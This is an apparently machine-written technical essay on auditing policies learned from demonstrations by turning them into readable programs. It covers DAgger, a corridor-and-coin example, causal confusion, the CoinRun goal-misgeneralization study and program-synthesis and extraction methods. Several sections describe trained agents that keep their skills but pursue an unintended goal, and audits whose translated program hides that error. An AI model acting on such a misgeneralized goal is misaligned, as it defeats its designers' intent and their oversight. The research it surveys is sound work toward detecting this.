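# Auditing behavior learned from demonstrations by converting it into inspectable programs

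## What demonstrations leave open and what an audit must show

Imitation learning builds an automatic controller from recorded examples instead of hand-written rules. Engineers record a person or an existing machine performing a task, such as driving a car or moving objects with a robot arm, and train a system to do the same. The trained system is usually a neural network, whose behavior depends on a large set of numbers that nobody can read as rules. Such a network can reproduce every recorded example and still have learned something its teachers did not intend, and they may notice only when circumstances change. Auditors can look for the problem before then by expressing the learned behavior as a program that people can read, test and sometimes prove things about. Drawing conclusions from the program is harder than it looks, because it may describe the network inaccurately, and the network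 itself may have learned the task wrong.

In the study of sequential decisions, a state describes the situation at one moment, such as the position and speed of a car, and an action is what the system does in that state. A policy is a rule, in any form, that gives an action for each state. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) writes a deterministic policy as π(s) = a and a policy that outputs probabilities as π(a | s). A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and the actions a demonstrator took in them.

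Behavior cloning, the simplest method of imitation, treats the demonstrations as separate state–action pairs and uses supervised learning to train a policy to predict the recorded action from the recorded state. If the policy outputs probabilities, training lowers the average of −log π(a | s) over all the pairs, which makes the demonstrator's actions likely under the policy. Demonstrations carry know-how that is hard to write down, such as how firmly to grip a wet cup, an example from *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning. According to the same survey, a low imitation error does not guarantee success once the policy runs on its own.

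### Compounding errors and DAgger

Supervised learning's usual guarantees hold only when the inputs in use resemble the training inputs. This condition fails in control because the policy's own actions determine which state comes next. If a driving policy cloned from human demonstrations drifts toward the edge of the road, it receives a view that the demonstrations don't include, because the human never drifted there. Its next action is then little better than a guess, and a wrong action moves the car even further off course.

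*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a bound on this effect. If the policy errs with probability ε per step on the states the demonstrator visits, an episode lasts T steps, and each step costs at most 1, the cloned policy's expected cost can exceed the demonstrator's by as much as T²ε. The bound grows with T² because the first error can happen at any of T steps, each with probability about ε, and the policy may then incur extra cost at every remaining step. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound allows an extra cost of 10, whereas errors that each affected only one step would add at most 0.1. The bound is tight, since the cost does grow this way on some problems.

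Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It starts with behavior cloning, then lets the learned policy act while the demonstrator supplies the right action for each state the policy enters. DAgger adds these pairs to the earlier data, trains the next policy on the whole collection, and repeats. It returns the policy that does best in validation. The extra cost stays near uTε, where ε measures error on the states the learner itself visits and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the remaining cost if the demonstrator takes over right after it. u is small when mistakes are easy to recover from, but when one mistake ruins the rest of the episode, u can be as large as T and the advantage over behavior cloning disappears.

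Ross and colleagues tried this on two video games. In Super Tux Kart, where a kart can fall off a floating track, more laps of human driving did not improve the cloned controller, because the laps were nearly alike and contained no recoveries. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each with one lap of about 1,000 states, the controller never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned controller often left Mario stuck against an obstacle. The demonstrator, a planning algorithm, always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the controller had not learned what to do right next to one. *Aero-VPA* (2026) still uses the technique for autonomous drone flight, with a planner labeling every state the drone visits.

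### A corridor with a coin in it

DAgger deals with states that the learner reaches but the demonstrator did not. A wrong rule can still go undetected if it only affects states that neither of them reaches, because DAgger does not cover those.

Suppose a walker is in a corridor of ten cells, numbered 0 to 9, with a wall after cell 9. A coin lies in one of the cells, and a state consists of two numbers, the walker's position and the coin's. At each step the walker goes left, goes right or stops. In every demonstration the coin is at cell 9, and the demonstrator walks right from cell 0 and stops at the coin. Program A moves toward the coin and stops on it. Program B moves right until it reaches the wall, then stops. Both output "right" in cells 0 to 8 and "stop" in cell 9, so they agree on every demonstration, and more demonstrations of the same kind would not distinguish them. If the coin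 is at cell 4 instead, A stops there, while B continues to cell 9.

The corridor has 100 states, and the demonstrations cover only the ten in which the coin is at cell 9. Any of the three actions is consistent with the demonstrations in each of the other 90 states, so 3⁹⁰ deterministic policies, about 10⁴³, fit them perfectly. Programs A and B give different actions in 54 of the 100 states. Even so, a walker that starts at cell 0 with the coin at cell 4 takes the same first four steps under either program, and an observer who left at that point would have seen no difference. DAgger would not help, because the coin stays at cell 9 whatever the learner does, and the demonstrator's labels still fit both programs.

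The learning method's inductive bias, its tendency to arrive at some rules rather than others among those that fit the data, then determines which rule is learned. The aim is intended generalization, which means acting in new situations as the demonstrators would have wanted, but the data do not contain what they wanted. If the demonstrator was walking down to check a door at the far end, the intended rule is B rather than A.

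### Documented cases

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) shows that extra information can make an imitator worse. In its example, a car's dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A cloned policy that sees the dashboard can achieve a low training error by predicting braking from the light, but on the road it brakes only when the light is already on. The policy has mistaken an effect of the demonstrator's action for its cause, an error the paper calls causal misidentification or causal confusion.

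The experiments compared identical networks trained on the same demonstrations in five standard control tasks. One network received only the original observations, and the other also received the demonstrator's previous action, which appeared as a small symbol on the screen in the Atari games. Both reached near-zero error on held-out demonstrations. When the networks performed the tasks themselves, those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the network given the previous action had lower error on held-out demonstrations but also a lower score.

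De Haan and colleagues also reproduce Dequan Wang and colleagues' results from a driving simulator. A policy with access to the car's past trajectory predicted held-out demonstrations better than one without it (perplexity 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). But when it drove, it covered about half the distance (144.92 against 268.95) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.49 ± 5.72 against 3.38 ± 2.55). The collision counts vary widely, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size. Still, anyone who chose the policy that better fit the demonstrations would have chosen the worse driver.

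Unlike the coin error, the brake light error can be exposed by the learner's own mistakes. A learner that fails to brake reaches states in which a pedestrian is ahead and the brake light is off, and a demonstrator's label in such a state reveals the fault. De Haan and colleagues train policies for many possible sets of causes at once and query the demonstrator where those policies disagree. DAgger also corrected the fault in their tests, but needed hundreds of queries on one task and tens of thousands on another. The problem still occurs. The drone policy in *Aero-VPA* copied its own last velocity command, and when the designers withheld that input, the policy used the measured velocity as a shortcut instead.

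CoinRun is a larger version of the corridor example, although its agent learned through reinforcement learning, by trial and error from a reward, rather than from demonstrations. In this platform game, the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps. The coin was the only source of reward and always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers placed the coin at random, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but doesn't pursue the intended goal.

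They also checked which wrong rule the agent had learned, since "go right" and "go to the wall" fit the training levels equally well. In levels where the agent could pass through the end wall, it did so all 114 times it reached the wall, so "go right" is the better description. Program B, which includes "until the wall", would have described this agent slightly wrongly, and nobody could have detected the error in ordinary levels.

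A success rate can hide all this. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent picked up the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent did so in 55.50%. Without the baseline, the trained agent's result would look like partial success. Coins often lie on the agent's path, and the trained agent may have reached slightly more of them because it dodges monsters and lava.

The amount of variety in training needed to prevent the failure is less clear. Langosco and colleagues found a great improvement when just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins, and in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls a level distinguishing if some policy that is ideal for the wrong goal does badly on the right one, as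 with a coin away from cell 9. In two of its three maze games, ordinary training misgeneralized until about 10% of levels were distinguishing, and in the third until about 1%. The paper also proves that if the best possible return is 1, a policy that follows the wrong goal everywhere loses at most the share of levels that are distinguishing. When those levels are rare, training can therefore stop very close to the optimum and still accept the wrong policy.

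Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) report the clearest recent evidence on imitation itself in *When Listening Becomes Easier*. They trained robot policies on two tasks, each named in a text instruction and always paired with its own irrelevant visual cue, such as a camera angle. They then gave the policies the instruction for one task with the cue for the other. Two general-purpose robot models, π0 and π0.5, succeeded in 70% and 66% of trials on the familiar pairs. On the swapped pairs, both models failed every trial and followed the cue in 99% and 100% of trials.

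A comparison in another simulator isolates the role of the learning method. Two versions of a smaller model, SmolVLA, had the same architecture and the same 400 demonstrations, but the part that produces actions started from pretrained weights in one and random weights in the other. On familiar pairs, they succeeded in 98% and 95% of trials, respectively. On crossed pairs, the randomly initialized version always followed the cue. The pretrained version never did, but it succeeded in only 5% of trials because it mostly failed in other ways. Like A and B in the corridor example, the two networks learned opposite habits from identical data and scored nearly the same on familiar cases.

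Once engineers know which coincidence has misled a policy, they can often repair the policy with new data. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe a physical robot that chose its task from the camera viewpoint and ignored the instruction. Its success rate on new pairings of viewpoint and instruction was 0.2, and adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, raised it to 0.75. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a book-pulling robot that relied on background color. Rebalancing the demonstrations raised its success rate from 44% to 84%. Finding the coincidence is harder, and Xing and colleagues concede that they cannot pinpoint which ones matter in policies trained on very large mixed collections. A readable account of the policy would be most useful there.

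### One policy in several notations

A programmatic policy is a policy written as a program, in a generous sense of the word. Saulières sorts the readable policies in the literature into hierarchies, rule sets, decision trees, graphs, equations and programs proper. Program A fits several of these forms. As a decision tree, a series of questions that ends in an action, it reads:

```
Is coin - position greater than 0?
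    yes: right
    no:  Is coin - position less than 0?
             yes: left
             no:  stop
```

As a state machine, which has a small number of modes and conditions for changing between them, it has two modes:

```
SEEK: step toward the coin; if position = coin, switch to REST
REST: stop
```

And in Python, next to Program B:

```python
def program_a(position, coin):
    if position < coin:
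        return "right"
    if position > coin:
        return "left"
    return "stop"

def program_b(position, coin):
    if position < 9:
        return "right"
    return "stop"
```

The notations are not quite interchangeable. The state machine has memory, so it stays in REST if someone moves the coin after the walker has stopped, whereas the tree and the Python function would make the walker set off again.

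The available building blocks also affect how compact a program can be. The tree above tests the difference between two numbers. A tree that can test only one number at a time needs at least 28 leaves for the same policy, because each leaf covers a rectangular block of states and the boundary where position equals coin runs diagonally. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) reports the same problem in Atari games, where differences between coordinates were essential for compact trees that play as well as the network. Designers often fix the building blocks in advance in a domain-specific language, a small programming language whose grammar determines which programs one can write for a task.

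Program B is the shorter of the two, and its code never uses the coin's position. The approach is appealing because a reader can easily see this in the code. But a learning method that favors short rules would produce B, and Langosco and colleagues expect unintended goals to be generally easier to learn than intended ones.

A neural network is also a program, a long sequence of multiplications, additions and comparisons. Program A can be written as a network with two hidden units, one computing max(0, coin − position) and the other max(0, position − coin). The first is the score for "right", the second is the score for "left", "stop" has a constant score of 0.5, and the action with the highest score is chosen. Anyone who can follow the Python can follow this network. Ordinary networks are opaque because they have millions of such units, the units have no names, and no visible branch marks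 where one case ends and another begins. Programs in the everyday sense can be opaque too. Kohler and colleagues point out that earlier extraction methods could return trees with too many rules for a person to interpret, although every rule was visible. Size, named variables and visible control flow therefore matter more for inspection than whether something is called a program.

### The argument behind an audit

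Suppose an auditor reads a program and concludes that the system in use will act as its makers intended. The conclusion rests on four premises:

1. The program acts as the deployed policy does in the states that will arise.
2. A reader can foresee what the program does.
3. The reader, or a written specification, can tell an intended rule from an unintended one.
4. The program's named inputs measure what their names say.

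Each can fail while the others hold. In the corridor example, suppose a network has learned B. The auditor collects its actions in states with the coin at cell 9 and fits a program to them. The result is A, which matches the network in all ten states. The auditor approves A, the company deploys the network, and the network walks past the coin. Fidelity, which is how closely a program's actions match those of the network it stands for, was perfect on the states the auditor tried and poor on the states that came up later.

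A person can easily predict what five lines of code will do. With a tree of a thousand branches, or a loop whose effect depends on a long history, they may be unable to predict the outcome even if they can trace each line.

Judging a program requires knowledge from outside it. B, for example, looks wrong only to someone who knows that the coin matters. A specification, a precise statement of what the behavior must or must not do, can supply that knowledge. One such specification is "from any start, the walker comes to rest on the coin". A computer can check all 100 combinations of start and coin position, and A passes in all of them while B fails in 90. The specification must also be relevant. Both programs satisfy "the walker never leaves the corridor", so a proof of it would be reassuring but would not help tell them apart.

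The names of a program's inputs are the easiest part to trust without checking. In a real corridor, `coin` would be the output of an image-recognition component. If that component learned from pictures in which the coin always lay at the end, it may report the location of the end wall instead. Program A would then receive `coin = 9` wherever the coin was and walk to cell 9, behaving like Program B. Reading the program would not reveal this. The worry is realistic because Gerigk and colleagues traced the misleading effect of visual cues to the early layers of the robot models. A program that took its inputs from later layers of such a network could inherit the fault, and the input names would not reveal it.

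A program can differ from the network it was translated from, and the network can separately differ from what was intended. If the network has learned B, an exact translation also does B, which is valuable because it shows how the network differs from the intention. In the example of the hasty auditor, both differences were large, and the error in translation hid the error in learning.

If the organization deploys the program itself, there is no gap between program and network, because the auditor reads the policy that runs. Saulières makes the same distinction in the literature, counting 54 works on policies that are readable in their own right and 34 on readable surrogates for an opaque policy. Deploying the program settles only the first premise. The program must now do the job as well as the network would have, someone must still understand it and check its inputs, and a program that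 fits all ten demonstrated states of the corridor can still be B.

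## Synthesizing a program directly from demonstrations

Engineers who want a readable policy can skip the neural network and use program synthesis, which automatically searches for a program that meets a specification. Here, the specification is the demonstrations' recorded states and actions. Engineers deploy the program itself, but an auditor still needs to know how the search chose it from the many programs that fit the demonstrations.

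### Grammar, search and elimination

A search needs a precise definition of its candidates, and a grammar provides one. Here is a small grammar for the corridor with the coin:

```
program    ::=  action
             |  if condition then action else program
condition  ::=  value < value
value      ::=  position | coin | 0 | 1 | ... | 9
action     ::=  left | right | stop
```

Each line lists the possible replacements for the word on its left, separated by vertical bars. Starting from `program` and making replacements until no replaceable words remain produces a complete candidate. The 12 possible values give 144 conditions, so the grammar contains 3 programs without a test, 1,296 with one test and 559,872 with two. Each further test multiplies the number by 432.

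Enumerative search, the simplest method, goes through the candidates from smallest to largest. It runs each one on the demonstrated states and discards it if any action differs from the demonstrator's. In the corridor demonstrations, where the coin is always at cell 9, no program without a test fits. Three programs with one test do:

```
if position < 9    then right else stop     Program B
if 8 < position    then stop  else right    Program B, written differently
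if position < coin then right else stop     Program C
```

Program C is new. It walks right to the coin, but it stands still if the coin is behind it. Program A, which approaches the coin from either side, also survives, but it needs two tests:

```
if position < coin then right else if coin < position then left else stop
```

It is one of 1,927 remaining programs of that size. Some of the others contain a condition that never held in the demonstrations, such as `coin < 5`, followed by an arbitrary action.

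Enumeration soon becomes too slow, so many synthesizers use a constraint solver, a general tool for finding values that satisfy logical conditions. *PLANS* (Dang-Nhu, 2020) uses one on demonstrations from a simple grid world and a shooter game. Its grammar has `if`, `while` and `repeat`, and its conditions can refer only to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the way ahead is clear. The solver fills in the blanks in a partial program. If any program of the permitted size fits the demonstrations, the solver will find one, and every program it returns fits them. This guarantee covers only the demonstrations supplied, so A and B both satisfy it.

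The grammar determines which programs the search can consider. If the designers leave out `coin`, every candidate depends on position alone. The demonstrations fix the action at all ten positions, so every candidate that matches them then behaves exactly like B. An auditor cannot tell from the final program alone whether the search rejected A or never considered it, so they also need to see the grammar.

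### Asking the demonstrator about disagreements

When several candidate programs remain, the synthesizer can search for a distinguishing input, which is a state where they choose different actions, and query the demonstrator about what to do there. With the walker at cell 6 and the coin at cell 4, A moves the walker left, B moves it right and C stops it, so one answer is enough to tell all three apart. Unlike DAgger, a synthesizer can query the demonstrator about states that nobody has visited.

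*Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis* (Jha, Gulwani and colleagues, 2010) combined a constraint solver with an oracle, a source of correct answers, to synthesize short loop-free programs and make sense of deliberately obscured code. *Choose, Don't Label* (2026) describes how such systems choose which inputs to ask about. The system writes a formula that holds for exactly those inputs on which candidate programs differ, and a solver finds one such input. A more elaborate version looks for the input on which the most pairs of programs differ. The system stops asking when all the remaining programs agree on every input it could ask about.

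People have limited patience for questions, so it helps to ask the most informative one first. In *Information-theoretic User Interaction*, Tiwari, Radhakrishna and colleagues (2020) sample programs that fit the examples and choose the question whose answer is most uncertain given those programs. If A, B and C are equally likely, the question about cells 6 and 4 has three equally likely answers, so the answer gives log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of information. If the walker and coin are both at cell 4, A and C stop and only B moves, so the answer gives about 0.92 bits. They show that finding the best questions is hard in general, and their method picks questions greedily, one at a time.

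A question can also be about the program itself. *Interactive Program Synthesis* (2017) describes a version for FlashFill, a tool that learns spreadsheet transformations from examples. The system asks whether the program should use a particular input at all. In the corridor, the equivalent question would be whether the rule should depend on where the coin is. Answering "yes" eliminates B, and nobody has to imagine an unusual corridor. If no question seems likely enough to help, the system asks nothing and accepts its highest-ranked candidate.

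Questions can only separate programs that the grammar contains. If the grammar lacks `coin`, all the remaining programs agree on every state, and the synthesizer returns B without asking a question. A robot also has far more than 100 possible states, and a solver may pick one that a person cannot easily picture or judge.

### The preference for short programs

If nobody is available to answer questions, the synthesizer usually chooses the smallest program that fits the demonstrations. This is meant to make the program capture something the demonstrations share, because a longer program could store each one as a special case. Dang-Nhu's system starts with a tight limit on the number of branches and loops and raises it only when the solver finds no solution.

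*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical argument that goes back to Ray Solomonoff (1964). If a learner gives shorter programs a higher prior probability, its total expected prediction error has a limit that depends on the length of the shortest program that generates the data. The theorem is about further data from the same source, though. As long as the coin stays at cell 9, B makes no errors, so a learner could settle on B permanently without exceeding the limit.

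In the corridor, a synthesizer that minimizes the number of tests returns B or C, depending on which it tries first. If it also counts the variables a program reads, it returns B. Neither version returns A, because A needs an extra test for a leftward move that the demonstrator never made. Preferring short programs removes arbitrary additions like the branch for `coin < 5`, but it does not reliably remove a coincidence that is simpler to write than the intended rule.

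### Noise, missing labels and long tasks

Exact matching works only if the demonstrations are recorded without errors, because one wrongly recorded action is enough to eliminate the correct program. In Dang-Nhu's system, a neural network translates each video into actions and yes-or-no facts. For more than 99% of the test programs in the shooter game, the network misread at least one item in the 25 demonstrations. When the solver received all the demonstrations, only 25.8% of the synthesized programs behaved correctly from new starting states. Discarding the demonstrations about which the network was least confident raised the figure to 88.0%.

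Robot recordings pose further problems because they often consist of raw movements without named actions and may last for dozens of steps. The main systems for handling these problems date from 2019 to 2024. Their results are now of historical interest, especially where they depended on the language models of the time.

In *From explanation to synthesis*, Burke, Penkov and Ramamoorthy (2019) derived a program with loops from one demonstration. A robot visited four colored blocks and a rubber duck in order, turned back at the duck, and repeated the tour. Their method divides the motion into segments, each moving the robot's joints toward a goal pose. It then gives similar segments the same symbol and searches the resulting string for patterns, turning repeated stretches into loops and palindromes into there-and-back movements.

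The synthesized program resembled the one that had produced the demonstration, but it stopped after six loops because the recording had ended, whereas the original ran indefinitely. In a second task, building a tower, the method treated placing a block at each new position as a separate action and produced a fixed sequence with 15 different controllers. Burke and colleagues report no task success rate, and they note that any number of programs could produce the same trace.

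Xin, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Programmatic Imitation Learning from Unlabeled and Noisy Demonstrations*, addressed missing labels with a system called PLUNDER. In one task, a car drives from one stop sign to the next. The recordings contain its speed and acceleration, but they don't indicate when the driver decided to accelerate, hold speed or brake. PLUNDER estimates these decisions and the program in alternation:

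1. It starts with a trivial program that switches between actions with probability 0.1.
2. It uses the current program to sample sequences of decisions that could explain the recorded accelerations.
3. It searches for a program that makes those sequences likely, subtracting a penalty proportional to the program's size.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 with the new program until the fit is good enough.

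To keep the search manageable, step 3 mostly tries small edits to the previous program, such as adding a condition or replacing an "and" with an "or". The conditions are probabilistic. For example, the probability of braking changes smoothly around a threshold distance, so one driver who brakes late does not rule out the program. The final stop-sign program holds the vehicle's speed as it nears the recommended maximum and brakes when the estimated stopping distance approaches the distance to the sign.

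Xin and colleagues tested PLUNDER on five simulated tasks: stopping at signs, passing traffic, merging, moving an object with a robot arm, and stacking two boxes. On average, its programs chose the right action label 95% of the time and completed the tasks in 90% of runs. For two of the driving tasks, the researchers also collected demonstrations from people using joysticks. The resulting programs had 196 and 98 elements, about twice as many as the programs learned from computer-generated demonstrations of the same tasks (96 and 46). People's less regular behavior thus produced longer programs, which are harder to read.

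*Programming-by-Demonstration for Long-Horizon Robot Tasks (Extended Version)* (Patton, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest measurement, using household chores, of how often a program that fits the demonstrations is the wrong one. In its example, a hotel worker visits two rooms, puts three dirty sheets into laundry bins and leaves a clean one on its bed. The paper's system, PROLEX, first reduces each step to its type, so that grabbing one sheet and grabbing another become the same symbol. It then looks for short patterns that match the whole sequence of symbols. Repetition in a pattern becomes a loop and an optional part becomes an `if`, which gives an outline of the program with blanks for the objects and conditions.

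PROLEX fills the blanks by trial, but it can rule out some outlines early. For example, it can reject an outline that grabs every sheet, because there are four sheets and the worker grabbed three. A language model determines which fillings to try first. For sheets that belong in a laundry bin, it ranks `dirty` well above `white`. If the dirty sheets were all white and the clean one was blue, both conditions would fit, and PROLEX would choose `dirty` because of the model's general knowledge of laundry. This knowledge can give a clue to the demonstrator's intention that program length cannot, provided that the demonstrator wants what people usually want.

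The researchers wrote programs for 40 chores by hand and ran them in three simulated environments to generate demonstrations, so they knew the intended program in all 120 cases. Given two minutes, PROLEX found a program that fit the demonstration in 80% of cases. Of those programs, 81% were equivalent to the intended one, so about one in five fit the demonstration but was still wrong.

Patton and colleagues trace these errors to demonstrations with too little variety. If an environment contained only one object of some type, PROLEX could omit the loop needed for several. If the demonstrator acted on every object of a type, the demonstration didn't show that the action should depend on a condition such as `dirty`. PROLEX did better in cluttered environments, where fewer programs happened to act on exactly the same objects. Someone who plans to audit a policy can therefore include objects that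 the demonstrator deliberately leaves alone.

### ROTE: candidates from a language model

Newer systems use a language model to write whole programs. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* describes one called ROTE (Representing Others' Trajectories as Executables). ROTE gives the model a record of what an agent saw and did, and prompts it to write a concise Python program that explains the behavior. Python can express any rule, so no handmade grammar limits the candidates. But ROTE considers only the 30 programs that the model writes, so it can't find a rule that is missing from all of them, just as a search over a grammar without `coin` can't find a rule about the coin.

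ROTE weights the candidates by Bayes' rule. For a program m and observed pairs of states and actions (s₁, a₁), (s₂, a₂) and so on,

P(m | observations) ∝ P(m) × ∏ P(aᵢ | sᵢ, m).

P(aᵢ | sᵢ, m) is 1 − ε if m outputs the action that the agent took, and ε / (|A| − 1) otherwise, where |A| is the number of possible actions. The small number ε allows for noise, so one mismatch lowers a program's weight without eliminating it. The prior P(m) is the product of the probabilities that the language model assigned to each piece of the program's text. It favors code that the model is likely to write, and it tends to favor short code because each extra piece multiplies the product by at most 1. ROTE predicts the next action by a weighted vote of the programs and replaces any program that predicts no action correctly in 20 steps.

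In the corridor, with three actions and ε = 0.1, a correct prediction contributes a factor of 0.9 and a wrong one a factor of 0.05. A and B both score 0.9¹⁰, about 0.35, on the ten demonstrated steps, so their relative weights are the same as in the prior. If the walker stepped left toward a coin behind it, A's weight relative to B's would increase by a factor of 18.

Jha and colleagues first tested ROTE on ten scripted agents in a grid world with walls and colored blocks. Most agents patrol a fixed route, and others look for blocks of a certain color. The best version of ROTE correctly predicted 52.2% of the agents' next ten actions. Asking a language model to predict the actions directly gave 34.0%, and a method that infers the agent's goals and beliefs gave 20.2%. Random guessing among the six actions would give about 17%.

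The researchers then had ten people act out the same ten scripts without seeing the code. This behavior was harder to predict. ROTE got 32.9% of the next ten actions right, compared with 17.6% for direct prompting. In separate studies, people watched 20 steps and predicted the next five. ROTE matched their accuracy in predicting a human player's next action, and its accuracy on the scripted agents did not differ significantly from theirs. The lack of a significant difference does not show that ROTE and people were equally accurate, but the people had an advantage because they had already watched three other recordings of the same agent.

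ROTE's performance relative to people varied by task. It did better than people on some repetitive behavior, such as moving up if possible and otherwise down, but people were much better at anticipating a clockwise patrol and at tasks with a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. An unintended rule may well involve a goal, so this is a significant weakness for auditing.

ROTE's programs also worked on new maps. Given 20 steps of an agent's behavior, ROTE predicted the agent's next ten actions in a different layout without revising the programs or their weights. Its accuracy fell but stayed above that of every alternative tested, including behavior cloning. This is encouraging because a program that had only recorded positions on the first map would have failed on the second.

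The largest test used Partnr, a household simulator in which agents driven by language models do chores such as finding a plate and cleaning it. ROTE's predictions of which of 19 tools an agent would use next were correct 53.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for direct prompting. The test covered only the choice of tool, such as picking something up or exploring, not the object it was applied to. Requiring the programs to be state machines reduced the accuracy of ROTE's main model to 44.0%.

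All these experiments measure prediction, and none tests whether someone reading ROTE's programs could discover an unintended rule. The paper's sample programs give reason for caution, because they are easy to read but reveal little about the agent. The one for the grid world picks a random free direction unless the agent is standing on a block, although none of the ten scripted agents moves at random. The one for the household simulator explores whenever that action is available, so its more elaborate branches may never run.

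Two of the scripted agents would make a good test of auditing. Both patrol the edge of the grid clockwise, but one detours around colored blocks. An auditor would want to know whether ROTE's program refers to the blocks, and a score for predicted actions does not show this.

### InterPReT: instructions for the structure, demonstrations for the numbers

Demonstrators can often explain what matters in a task, and a synthesizer can use that explanation directly. In *InterPReT* (Zhu, Oh and Simmons, 2026), a language model turns a user's instructions into the structure of a program, and the demonstrations determine its numerical parameters. If the user writes "slow down before turns", the model might define a desired speed that depends on the sharpness of the next corner. Ordinary imitation training then sets the strength of that dependence. The user sees an English description of the program,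 watches it drive, and can add or remove instructions and demonstrations.

The researchers tested this with 34 people, most of whom had little or no experience developing AI. Half used instructions and demonstrations to teach a car in a racing game, and the other half trained a standard neural network with demonstrations alone. Both groups reached similar average speeds on the training track (51.5 and 49.6 on the study's scale), but those who gave instructions used 44% less demonstration data. Their policies were also faster by about 8 points on unseen tracks (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 14.4), and by about 11 points when the researchers added noise to the car's actions (1.6 to 20.4). The intervals are wide, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

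The instructions seem to matter. Policies did worse in every condition when the language model designed a structure without them. Policies also did worse when the instructions were used only to select the inputs to a standard network.

For the corridor, "walk to the coin" would probably be enough to make the program refer to the coin. But fitted numbers can reintroduce the ambiguity. If the program's target is w × `coin` + (1 − w) × 9, every value of w fits demonstrations in which the coin is at cell 9. Zhu and colleagues describe a related limitation. If a user writes "go fast" but drives slowly, the system learns that slow speed as the meaning of "fast".

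Fitting a program to demonstrations can reverse the intended effect of one of its terms, so variable names alone can mislead a reader. In *Iterative Policy Structure Refinement through Semantic Rollout Analysis*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) removed the human instructions and had a language model write both the program's structure and a series of tests for the fitted policy. One racing program contained a term that was supposed to slow the car when its wheels slipped. After training on a demonstration, the term's coefficient was +0.17, so it raised the target speed instead. The input labeled as slip was an average wheel reading, which the language model later interpreted as a signal of speed. Two revised versions of the input still produced positive coefficients, so the model constrained the coefficient to be zero or negative.

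Another test showed that the car steered back toward the center in only 14.9% of the steps it spent off the track, so the language model added a term for stronger recovery. Over several rounds, such revisions raised the average game score from 766.5 to 882.0, close to the human demonstrators' 871.0. The language model writes the tests from the program's structure and column names, and their standard of good driving may differ from the demonstrator's. The researchers acknowledge that the tests may not cover every way the policy can fail.

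## Extracting a program from a trained network by imitation

In policy extraction, engineers query a neural network trained on human demonstrations (the teacher) in many states and train a program (the student) to output the same actions. They can query the network in any state as often as they like, whereas people can answer only a limited number of questions about what they would do in imaginary situations.

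In the corridor, one query can distinguish Program A from Program B. If the walker and the coin are both at cell 4, a network that has learned A outputs "stop", and a network that has learned B outputs "right". The output shows what the network learned but not what the demonstrator wanted, so if extraction produces B, the program may accurately describe behavior the demonstrator didn't intend.

The auditor still has to query the network in the right states. Extraction methods usually collect states by running the network or the student in a simulator. If the coin is always in cell 9 in those runs, the extracted program could be either A or B, regardless of which one the network has learned. The auditor therefore has to move the coin before extracting a program.

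Most networks in this literature were trained with reinforcement learning rather than demonstrations. The imitation step is the same either way, but some methods also use the network's estimates of future reward, which a network trained by behavioral cloning does not have.

### Why one round of queries is not enough

The simplest approach is to record the network's inputs and outputs as it runs and fit a program to them. This is behavior cloning with a network as the demonstrator, and the program's errors compound as they do in other behavior cloning.

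*From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026), which turns networks into ordered lists of rules, shows that agreement with the teacher can be a misleading measure of a student. In LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, students trained in one pass crashed, with returns between −467 and −240. Increasing the students' resolution raised their agreement with the teacher on held-out states, yet almost none of them landed. Training with DAgger was necessary on this task. It also helped in CartPole, where the player balances a pole on a moving cart, but made little difference in Acrobot, a swinging task in which small errors tend to correct themselves.

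*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) also found that behavior cloning worked less well than DAgger. Even with the best imitation method for each group of tasks, the students reliably matched their teachers only on simple control problems. On simulated robots and Atari games, they performed worse than their teachers on average.

### NDPS: a sketch, a search and a teacher

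Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Neurally Directed Program Search, or NDPS. Its user supplies a policy sketch, a grammar that fixes the general shape of the program and leaves the details open. For a simulated racing car, the researchers expected that a few PID controllers would drive well if the program switched between them at the right moments. A PID controller, a standard device in engineering, tries to hold a sensor reading at a target. Its output adds up three terms, which depend on the current error, the sum of recent errors and the latest change. In simplified notation, the sketch is:

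```
program    ::=  controller
             |  if condition then program else program
controller ::=  c1 * (target - reading)
              + c2 * (sum of recent values of target - reading)
              + c3 * (previous reading - latest reading)
condition  ::=  weighted sum of sensor readings > 0
             |  condition and condition
             |  condition or condition
```

NDPS must find the number of branches, the conditions, the sensors and the constants. It works as follows:

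1. The trained network drives a lap, and NDPS records the sensor readings and the network's actions.
2. NDPS enumerates templates, which are programs with blanks for the numbers, starting with the shortest. It fills the blanks by Bayesian optimization, a method that uses the results of earlier trials to choose promising values for the next one. The aim is to match the network's recorded actions.
3. Each of the closest matches drives in the simulator, and the one with the highest reward becomes the current program.
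4. The current program drives a lap. NDPS queries the network about the readings that came up and adds the answers to the data.
5. NDPS generates programs with a similar structure to the current one, fits their constants, and moves to the program with the smallest total distance from the network's actions.
6. Steps 4 and 5 repeat until the reward stops improving.

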